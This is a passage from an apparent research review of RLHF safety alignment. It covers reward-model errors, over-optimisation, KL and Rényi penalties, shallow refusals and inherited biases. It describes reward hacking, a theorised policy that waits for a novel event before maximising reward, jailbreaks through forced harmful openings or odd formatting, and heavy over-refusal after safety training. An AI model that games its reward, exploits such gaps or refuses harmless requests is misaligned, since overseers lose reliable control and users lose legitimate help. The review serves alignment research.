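The reward can correct a harmful tendency when raters recognised the harm and their preferences reflect it, but preference labels often don't show whether an answer is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two popular safety datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it judged 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe; raters had picked the safer of two answers, and often both were harmful. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, it judged 87.2% of the rejected answers safe; raters had often rejected them for being unhelpful.

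A reward model can still usefully learn which of two harmful answers is worse, so Kumar and colleagues' description of the PKU labels as effectively inverted is too strong for reward modeling. But the model can't learn from such a pair that a harmless answer would be better than both. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

A model used as a judge can detect harmful behaviour that it would produce itself. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards from Qwen2.5-7B, which behaved safely in only 72.5% of tests. The trained model reached 97.5%. For each prompt, the judge received written guidance from a different model, which brought its scores closer to those of human annotators.

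**The reward model generalises to the prompt.** A reward model can fail to reproduce the preferences in its own training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project that had trained on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. It compared the model's rankings of those pairs with the rankings from an earlier version that had not trained on them. Agreement with the human choices rose from 57% to 74%, so the trained model still ranked 26% of the pairs the opposite way. On 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the human choice and the trained model did not.

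Training led the model to give higher scores to harmless text. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label each text for 19 features and estimated how much each feature added to the score. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training to +2.09 after, while the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By the odds rule, a reward gap of 2.09 at β = 1 would lower a harmful rate of 90% only to 53%. Reaching 1% with the same gap would take a β of about 0.31.

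Many of the human labels are doubtful, so the 26% is not purely an error rate. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts in 73% of pairs. When it favored one text, it agreed with the human choice on 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of those the reward model got right both times. Where both models disagree with the human label, they may be right about some pairs, or they may be making the same error. The reward model was also sensitive to superficial changes. Its agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71% when another model rewrote a sample of the texts in a different tone.

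Training one reward model on several values can make generalisation harder. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on only one. Many of the neurons that promoted one goal suppressed the other.

How well the training data covers a type of harm also matters. Kumar and colleagues sorted prompts by type of harm and trained models with DPO. The trained models gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time on types that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% on the more common types.

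**Training samples acceptable answers often enough.** Sun and colleagues drew four answers per prompt for their smaller models. A group of four contains at least one acceptable answer 34% of the time if 10% of the model's answers are acceptable, and only 4% of the time if 1% are. When all four answers get the same low score, the reward contributes nothing to the GRPO update.

Developers can raise these odds with a little supervised fine-tuning first. In the same work, fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 examples of safe reasoning raised its average training reward at step 20 from 0.42 to 0.75. At step 100, the fine-tuned model still had a higher reward, 0.89 compared with 0.72. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) recommends keeping such fine-tuning light so that the model's samples stay varied.

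That work also describes the opposite problem, which arose when training used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The model quickly learned to score well, and its answers got shorter. Many harmless answers earned the full reward, including ones with hardly any reasoning. Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, gave a better balance between safety and refusals.

### How much safety training reduces harmful answers

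*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that a 52-billion-parameter model's harmlessness scores on prompts designed to provoke it rose into the upper tail of the scores in the preference data. The same preference model produced these scores and supplied the training reward, so the rise shows that optimisation worked but is only indirect evidence that harm fell.

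Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to base models and their released chat versions, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and its chat version 0%. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%. The chat versions also had supervised fine-tuning, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the reward. The 0% result comes from a single pass over the 330 instructions and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

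Kumar and colleagues started closer to the question. They took three chat models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in versions from which others had removed the safety behaviour, then trained them with DPO at β = 0.1 on the cleaned preference pairs. On three benchmarks of harmful requests unlike the training prompts, the results were:

| Training | Average harmful rate | Range across models and benchmarks |
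|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 73.1–94.4% |
| Standard DPO | 23.5% | 2.1–45.9% |
| DPO from easy to hard pairs | 9.9% | 0.3–20.6% |

If all prompts were alike, the two reductions would correspond to score gaps of 2.9β and 3.9β under the odds rule. The models refused almost none of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so they did not achieve these reductions by refusing everything.

The easy-to-hard method counts a pair as easy if the untrained model's answer resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one. It splits the pairs into three stages, introduces harder pairs gradually within each stage, and makes the current model the new reference after each stage. Much of the gain seems to come from the order of the data, since introducing harder pairs gradually with a fixed reference already brought the average to about 14%. Replacing the reference could also contribute, because it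 lets the model move further from its starting point.

Sun and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their simplest runs used PPO or GRPO with one reward for whether the response was safe. On a benchmark that judges reasoning and answers separately, the share of safe final answers rose from between 51% and 85% before training to between 93% and 99.9% after. The reasoning improved much less, and in one case it got worse. PPO raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 85% to 98%, while its share of safe reasoning fell from 38% to 12%. The benchmark also counts reasoning as unsafe if it overlooks a risk, so much of this reasoning may contain no harmful instructions.

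A single reward can have this effect if it scores sound and unsound reasoning the same when both end in the same refusal. Sun and colleagues used separate rewards for identifying the danger, avoiding harmful content, keeping reasoning and answer consistent, and offering useful alternatives. These rewards, together with changes to the data and the training updates, brought the 14-billion-parameter model to 76% safe reasoning. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, rose from 38% to 73%.

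This improvement came with many more refusals of harmless requests. One model refused 4.7% of them before training and 47.7% after. Adding harmless prompts to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 22.3%, but safety on harmful prompts fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. In terms of the eight-case table, the reward corrected the harmful tendency but also suppressed acceptable answers.

Safety training with reinforcement learning can hurt performance on other tasks less than supervised learning does. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared the two methods on the same safety data. Both made a reasoning model safer, and reinforcement learning also slightly improved its results in mathematics.

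### Does the change reach beyond the first words?

A model can become safe on ordinary prompts by learning little more than how to begin a refusal. When Qi and colleagues forced the Llama-2 base model to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1% without any further training. They also compared base and chat models token by token on harmful answers and found that the models differed mostly in the first few tokens. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer and let the chat models continue, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

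The ideal policy π* could behave differently, because its formula still applies to the possible continuations once an opening is fixed. If the reward model gives a higher score to an answer that starts harmfully and then refuses than to one that continues harmfully, π* makes that recovery more common. But actual training must sample such an answer before it can reinforce the recovery. Qi and colleagues explain that a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces harmful openings, so it receives hardly any penalty for what would follow them.

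The way training updates the weights may add to the problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly change the model's predictions for early tokens and leave its later predictions close to the base model's. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument for RLHF, on the grounds that early tokens influence every later prediction.

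Recent methods also affect later parts of a response. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with standard DPO, which makes each token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with the easy-to-hard method. Even standard DPO therefore affected more than the opening words in these experiments. Sun and colleagues also found that responses to harmful prompts differed from the base model's throughout, while responses to ordinary prompts differed little.

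DPO can lower the probability of good answers as well as unsafe ones, so a lower probability for unsafe text does not guarantee a safe continuation. Forcing the models to begin with a harmful opening tests this more directly. This attack succeeded 82–89% of the time before training, 34–60% after standard DPO and 15–29% after the easy-to-hard method.

The original tendency can also return quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, six update steps raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

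### Harms that general preference data does not target

Training on broad preferences corrects some harms and worsens others. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with either PPO or DPO. They tested the models before and after:

| Test | Change |
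|---|---|
| Failing to call an immoral act immoral | From 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO |
| Toxic language | Almost none |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | From under 40% to over 80% |
| Accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions | Down by 25% on average |
| Leaking private information | Up by 12% on average |

The toxicity result fits the comparison data, in which an automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. The comparisons therefore gave only a weak signal against toxicity. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers slightly raised toxicity, and PPO or DPO then lowered it. Supervised fine-tuning also caused most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes and most of the loss of accuracy, so the reward was not the main source of either.

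Even the improvement in moral judgement is uncertain. The test asked whether an act was against human morality, and every act in it was, so "yes" was always correct. In the stereotype test, "yes" was always the biased answer. A model that had just become more likely to say "yes" would do better on the morality test and worse on the stereotype test, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found.

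## Does staying close to the base model protect against errors in the reward model?

One harmful answer in the ibuprofen example was a confident table of invented "safe" doses. The reference policy would rarely write this table, but the reward model wrongly gives it a high score. The score pushes training toward the table, and only the KL penalty counteracts that push. Whether the penalty is enough depends on β and on how large the reward model's errors get.

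### The price of an unlikely answer

By the log-odds formula, an answer that is e²⁰ times less likely than another (about 485 million times) draws level with it when its score is 20β higher. The Bradley–Terry formula translates that advantage into a predicted preference among raters:

| β | Score advantage needed | How often raters would pick the unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | All but about once in 485 million |
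| 0.1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 55% |

At β = 1, the reward model could override the base model only if it were wrong with near-total confidence, but at β = 0.1 an error of 2 points is enough. That is less than half the average gap between chosen and rejected answers for Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model in *Rufus-Air*.

Limiting the range of the scores gives a firmer guarantee. If all scores lie within 10 points of each other, the odds between two answers can't change by more than a factor of exp(10/β). At β = 1 this is about 22,000, so an answer that starts out e²⁰ times less likely than another remains at least e¹⁰ times less likely. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 10⁴³, which rules out very little.

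### Where the errors gather

A reward model's training loss is an average over the pairs in its dataset, so an error on a kind of answer that almost never appears there barely raises the loss. If one training answer in a million is of a certain kind, scoring that kind 10 points too high adds only 0.00001 to the average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The reward model learns to give low scores to harmful answers in ordinary styles, but it may still give a high score to a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space, because its training data contain almost no such text.

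Errors also arise when a pattern in the training data does not hold outside it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe a reward model that learns from its training pairs that longer answers are better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. They report that optimised policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

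Optimisation makes both problems worse because it selects for high scores. Even if the reward model overrates as many rare answers as it underrates, training promotes the overrated ones. The policy then produces more of the text that the reward model scores inaccurately. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current answers can break the loop, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is often too expensive.

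### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring it requires many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose score they treated as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and measured the gold reward of the results.

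The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

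Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one. For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did, so the same KL can correspond to different amounts of optimisation depending on the method.

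Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without any KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a larger penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. A penalty can therefore keep a policy out of the region where quality falls, but at a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores and no higher gold reward. The formula for π* helps explain this. The optimal policy has the highest proxy score available at its distance from the reference, but nothing in the objective makes the gold reward rise too. Gao and colleagues warn that their findings on the penalty may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

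The experiment also can't show what happens when the raters themselves prefer a harmful answer, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

The same pattern appears with newer models. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy without a KL penalty and checked it with a separate, larger "gold" reward model. With PPO, the gold score peaked at a KL of 27, when it had risen by 1.20 and the proxy score by 2.35. With GRPO, it peaked at a KL of 39, when it had risen by 1.27 and the proxy score by 2.80.

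Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of gold rewards and p the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a new prompt. The square root of K is the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. The second limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and say nothing about any others. About 2pM of these are candidates for the new prompt, and the best of that many draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average. A KL budget beyond log(1 + 2pM) can't raise this limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit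 errors.

The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 about doubles this logarithm, from 6.4 to 12.6. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward each proxy reached grew roughly with the square root of this logarithm, even when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm without the square root fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from the reference policy and did not train new policies. Their theory treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent, so it leaves out what a reward model can learn about one answer from similar ones.

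### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can keep a faulty reward from doing damage. It writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential function as the threshold rises, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution, for example, is light-tailed.

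Suppose the average score under the reference policy is 0. A new policy behaves like the reference policy, except that it gives answers scoring above some threshold t with probability 1/t. This raises its average score by at least 1. The KL divergence that this takes is very different for a heavy tail, in which the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1:

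| Threshold t | Share of answers above t under the new policy | KL, heavy tail | KL, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 500,000 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less KL divergence as the threshold rises. Replacing 1/t with c/t gives a gain of at least about c, so for any average score, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. No value of β prevents this. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true utility is light-tailed, the gain in utility approaches zero as the KL divergence does. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

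Light-tailed errors can be harmless if they are also independent of utility. Suppose utility V and error X are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies probabilities by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), which moves the average of each from 0 to 1/β, so half of every gain in score is a gain in utility. Weakening the penalty from β = 1 to β = 0.1 raises average utility from 1 to 10, and utility keeps rising as the penalty weakens further. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility grows without limit as β approaches zero for any independent, light-tailed V and X, provided that V has no upper bound and the scores have a continuous distribution.

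Gao and colleagues did find a peak, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on utility. In one of their examples, utility has a standard normal distribution. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of utility. But nearly all the extremely high scores belong to mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting for higher scores never brings the average utility much above 1. If the large errors fell on bad answers instead, the same selection would lower utility.

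Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores from a model based on Pythia 1.4B were approximately normally distributed across 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha were also approximately normally distributed across 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, but their distribution on random tokens was ambiguous.

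They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually high. The best one they found had a log-likelihood of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average score only about 0.026 higher, which raises the objective only if β is below about 0.002. Some recent training runs use a β that small, but a run would practically never sample this sequence by chance.

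These measurements don't settle the question, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Any real model also has a finite set of possible answers, so its scores are bounded and "heavy-tailed" describes them only approximately. Even where policies with enormous scores and no utility exist, training may not find them.

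### Worst-case results

Lukas and five co-authors seek a guarantee that assumes nothing about tails. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to an optimal policy with low regret. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible.

Such a guarantee exists if the data give every possible answer some probability and the average error is small enough. But the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest answer, so for language it is far too small to reach in practice. For a fixed level of error, the guarantee fails whenever some bad policy gives answers that the data hardly cover. It can even fail for every possible dataset. For example, if a thousand bad policies have no answers in common, the answers of at least one of them make up a thousandth of the data or less.

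A KL penalty does not restore the guarantee. The theorem for RLHF assumes that the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability, and that every prompt has at least one bad answer that is sufficiently unlikely under that policy. Under these assumptions, there is a reward model that predicts the raters' choices accurately on average but whose KL-penalised optimal policy has high regret.

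The guarantee fails for rare answers because the penalty grows slowly with rarity, while the loss that an error adds in reward-model training falls quickly. Suppose a bad answer has a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ and β is 1. For it to end up with 99% of the probability, the reward model must score it about 25 points above the other answers. If all the answers in the comparisons come from the reference policy, this error adds only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the reward model's average loss. For an answer a thousand times rarer, the required score advantage rises by only 7 points, but the added loss falls nearly 800-fold.

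The theorem proves only that such a reward model exists, not that training would produce one. It allows any reward model with a low average error, however strange, and assumes that the policy reaches its optimum. Neural networks usually do better than the worst case, and Lukas leaves open how many real failures have this cause. Still, jailbreaks that put a harmful request in an unusual form look much like the emoji example.

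Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make another worst-case argument in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They point out that the base model, which serves as the reference policy, only predicts what people would write or do. In a new situation, a good predictor is uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. A policy can therefore take those actions and still stay close to the base model.

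Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable rule and gives simpler rules more weight. Before an event has ever happened, the data can't rule out that people would switch to a new behaviour after it. If it takes 50 bits to describe the event and a reward-maximising behaviour that follows it, the predictor gives this possibility a weight of at least about 2⁻⁵⁰. A policy can therefore wait for the event and then maximise its reward indefinitely, with a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 35 nats. More training data hardly helps, since simple events without precedent keep occurring. Language models are not ideal predictors, but when Cohen and colleagues trained a policy with a penalty toward the base model Mixtral-8x7B, it did exploit the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They describe the result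 as bad but not catastrophic.

### A penalty that charges more for rare answers

KL divergence from the reference policy can stay small even when a policy sometimes gives an answer that the reference almost never gives. Suppose an answer has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference policy. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference has a KL divergence of only 0.15. Huang and colleagues instead measure the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own answers, which is about 100,000 here. The larger this number, the less the preference data can show about the policy's answers. They argue that KL is therefore too weak to prevent over-optimisation, and they change one line of DPO to add a penalty based on their measure. Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy, and it requires enough data to cover only that other policy, not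 every policy the model could represent.

Rényi divergence generalises both measures. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) × log [average of (π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α−1) over answers y drawn from π].

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of Huang and colleagues' measure, or 11.5 in the example. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the policy with the highest average score within a fixed Rényi budget. Unless the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the top-scoring answers, that policy is proportional to

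π_ref(y) × max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

where the threshold t depends on the budget. This weight grows far more slowly with the score than exp(r/β) does. At α = 2, an answer that is e²⁰ times less likely than another draws level only if its score exceeds t by 485 million times as much. For a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, Zhang and colleagues also prove that a fixed Rényi budget puts a finite limit on the average score, which a KL budget does not.

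One experiment compared KL and Rényi penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model and a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Raising the proxy scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, while keeping their signs, gave them heavy tails. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it generally rose and levelled off. Another test, in which the extreme scores came from attacks on a reward model's weaknesses, gave a similar result.

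The evidence is strongest for heavy-tailed scores, but Zhang and colleagues say that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also used a penalty coefficient of 1 throughout. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty, which may explain some of their stability.

Wang and colleagues reached a higher peak in gold reward without adding a divergence penalty. Their method changes the reward to protect against the worst plausible regret, and assumes that reward errors grow as the policy moves away from the reference. The gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and about 1.0 or less for two methods based on several reward models. The proxy score had risen by 2.53 at that point, so a large gap remained between proxy and gold.

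### Answers that are already likely

A policy that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence of 20 from the reference policy if the reference policy gives that answer with probability e⁻²⁰, but only 0.69 if the reference policy gives it half the time. Staying close to the reference policy therefore limits the damage from reward-model errors on unlikely text, but it does not protect against harmful text that the reference policy is already likely to produce.

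Suppose the reference policy tells the ibuprofen user "yes, that's fine" half the time. If the reward model scores this answer 2.2β above the alternatives, the optimal policy gives it 90% of the time. If the reward model scores all the answers the same, the rate stays at 50%. If it correctly scores the harmful answer lower, the rate falls, but it falls less when the penalty is stronger.

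## Why does a reward model share gaps with the base model?

Only the reward model can correct a harmful answer that the reference policy already gives often. It would be a stronger safeguard if its errors were unrelated to the reference policy's, but the two can be related in three ways. First, developers build the reward model from a language model, often one from the same family as the policy. Second, raters tend to choose text that a base model also finds likely. Third, the comparisons can omit the same harms as the pretraining text. These causes need to be addressed separately, because a reward model built from a different language model would still learn from the same raters and comparisons.

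### Inherited weights

The final layer of a reward model computes the score by multiplying h, the network's internal state at the last token, by a list of weights w. The score gap between answers A and B is therefore w · (h_A − h_B), which is small for any reasonable w if the network represents the two answers almost identically. If the original language model never learned to distinguish drugs that are safe with a blood thinner from drugs that are not, the new final layer can't make that distinction. Training has to change the layers below it, which it can do only if the training comparisons reflect the difference. The final layer can much more easily use a feature that the language model already represents strongly.

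In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "love", while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

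*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. The study used word lists from psychology and 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. For the best thing, the six Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based ones did, and ranked communion words lower. For the worst thing, both differences reversed, as expected if the differences reflect values and not just a higher score for certain words.

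The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from one family would beat one from the other about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The contrast is clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, these included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

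A second word list, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as answers to both the "best thing" and "worst thing" questions, and Gemma-based models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity, so these rankings don't show what the models value. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of model family and size, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

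The split between agency and communion exists before any reward modeling. Christian and colleagues calculated the log-probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, give to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama again ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher. The difference appeared in both the base models and the chat versions, from which developers usually build reward models.

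They then treated the difference between the two chat models as an implicit reward, the quantity behind DPO. The plain log-ratio works badly for this purpose because it can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the token's average probability:

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. A token with p = 10⁻⁹ and q = 10⁻¹² has a log-ratio of −6.9 but a weighted score of only about −3 × 10⁻⁹. Among the 85,517 tokens that both vocabularies contain, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score (0.50) and "Love" the second lowest (−0.39), just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size. All 21 results come from a single question, however.

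**How much preference data offsets the difference?** Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons collected by the developer Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed over the first few checkpoints, then stayed about the same for the last two-thirds of training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data left a smaller gap, and about 100,000 comparisons were needed to offset most of it.

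A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favored communion words even more than the Gemma-based one did, and training on the same amount of data, 106,000 comparisons, did not close the gap. On the Skywork data, the gap seemed to widen during training.

Developers can easily collect 100,000 comparisons, since HH-RLHF alone has 160,800. But the 100,000 figure applies to one pair of values and two model families, and other inherited tendencies may need more or less data. Christian and colleagues also examined two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a large gap between the Llama and Gemma versions. That team had added a training term to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and this term may also have preserved the model's values. The controlled experiments used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights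 and trains a small set of additional ones, so full training might remove more of the difference.

None of these results is directly about harm. Christian and colleagues write that RLHF and related methods effectively address style, tone and harmful content, and that the differences that persist are in values. A plausible explanation is that preference datasets contain many comparisons about harmful requests and very few about whether freedom matters more than love. If so, the tendencies a reward model inherits from its base model would matter most for harms that rarely appear in the comparisons.

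### Do likely answers get higher scores?

A reward model can inherit values from a language model without scoring likely text higher in general. Three findings suggest that the general link between likelihood and reward score is weak.

Christian and colleagues' first study, from 2025, compared each word's score with its frequency in English. Common words scored significantly higher in all ten reward models when the question asked for the best thing, in eight when it asked for the greatest, and in seven when it asked for the worst. Common words also tend to be positive, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the words' emotional tone held constant. The effect then appeared in two models for the best thing, five for the greatest and eight for the worst. The researchers suggest that the base model's word probabilities affect the scores. However, raters who like familiar words would produce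 the same pattern, and frequency in English only roughly approximates likelihood under a particular model.

Reward models also favor the writing of the language models they are built on. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had many reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and for Tülu. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain the result. The tendency persisted among reward models trained on the same preference data.

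Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured the link using likelihood. They calculated the log-likelihood per byte of 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts under ten language models. To isolate what was specific to each model, they subtracted the median of the other nine. An answer has a high value for Qwen, for example, if Qwen assigns it a much higher likelihood than most of the other models do. They then correlated these values with the scores from five reward models.

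The correlations were small, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the score rankings. For individual language models, the absolute values reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. Some correlations were negative, so a reward model can also give lower scores to text that is typical of a particular language model.

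These figures don't identify the cause. Fein and colleagues suggest that preference datasets contain many answers from the same few model families. If so, the reward models would have learned the styles from the data rather than inherited them through weights. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, whose scores have no common zero point. Because the measure removes whatever the ten models have in common, it can't show whether reward models give higher scores to text to which every language model assigns high probability.

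Developers have a practical reason to choose a reward model from the same family as the base model. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a policy from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The policy reached 59.5 to 60.7 with well-performing reward models that were built from Tülu models and trained on matching data. It reached only 54.5 to 56.4 with three reward models built on Llama's chat model, although these had higher benchmark scores than any in the first group. Tülu and the Llama chat model descend from the same Llama base model, so even a difference in fine-tuning seems to matter. Choosing a reward model from a distant family to avoid inherited gaps could therefore make the policy less capable.

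### Labels that favor likely text

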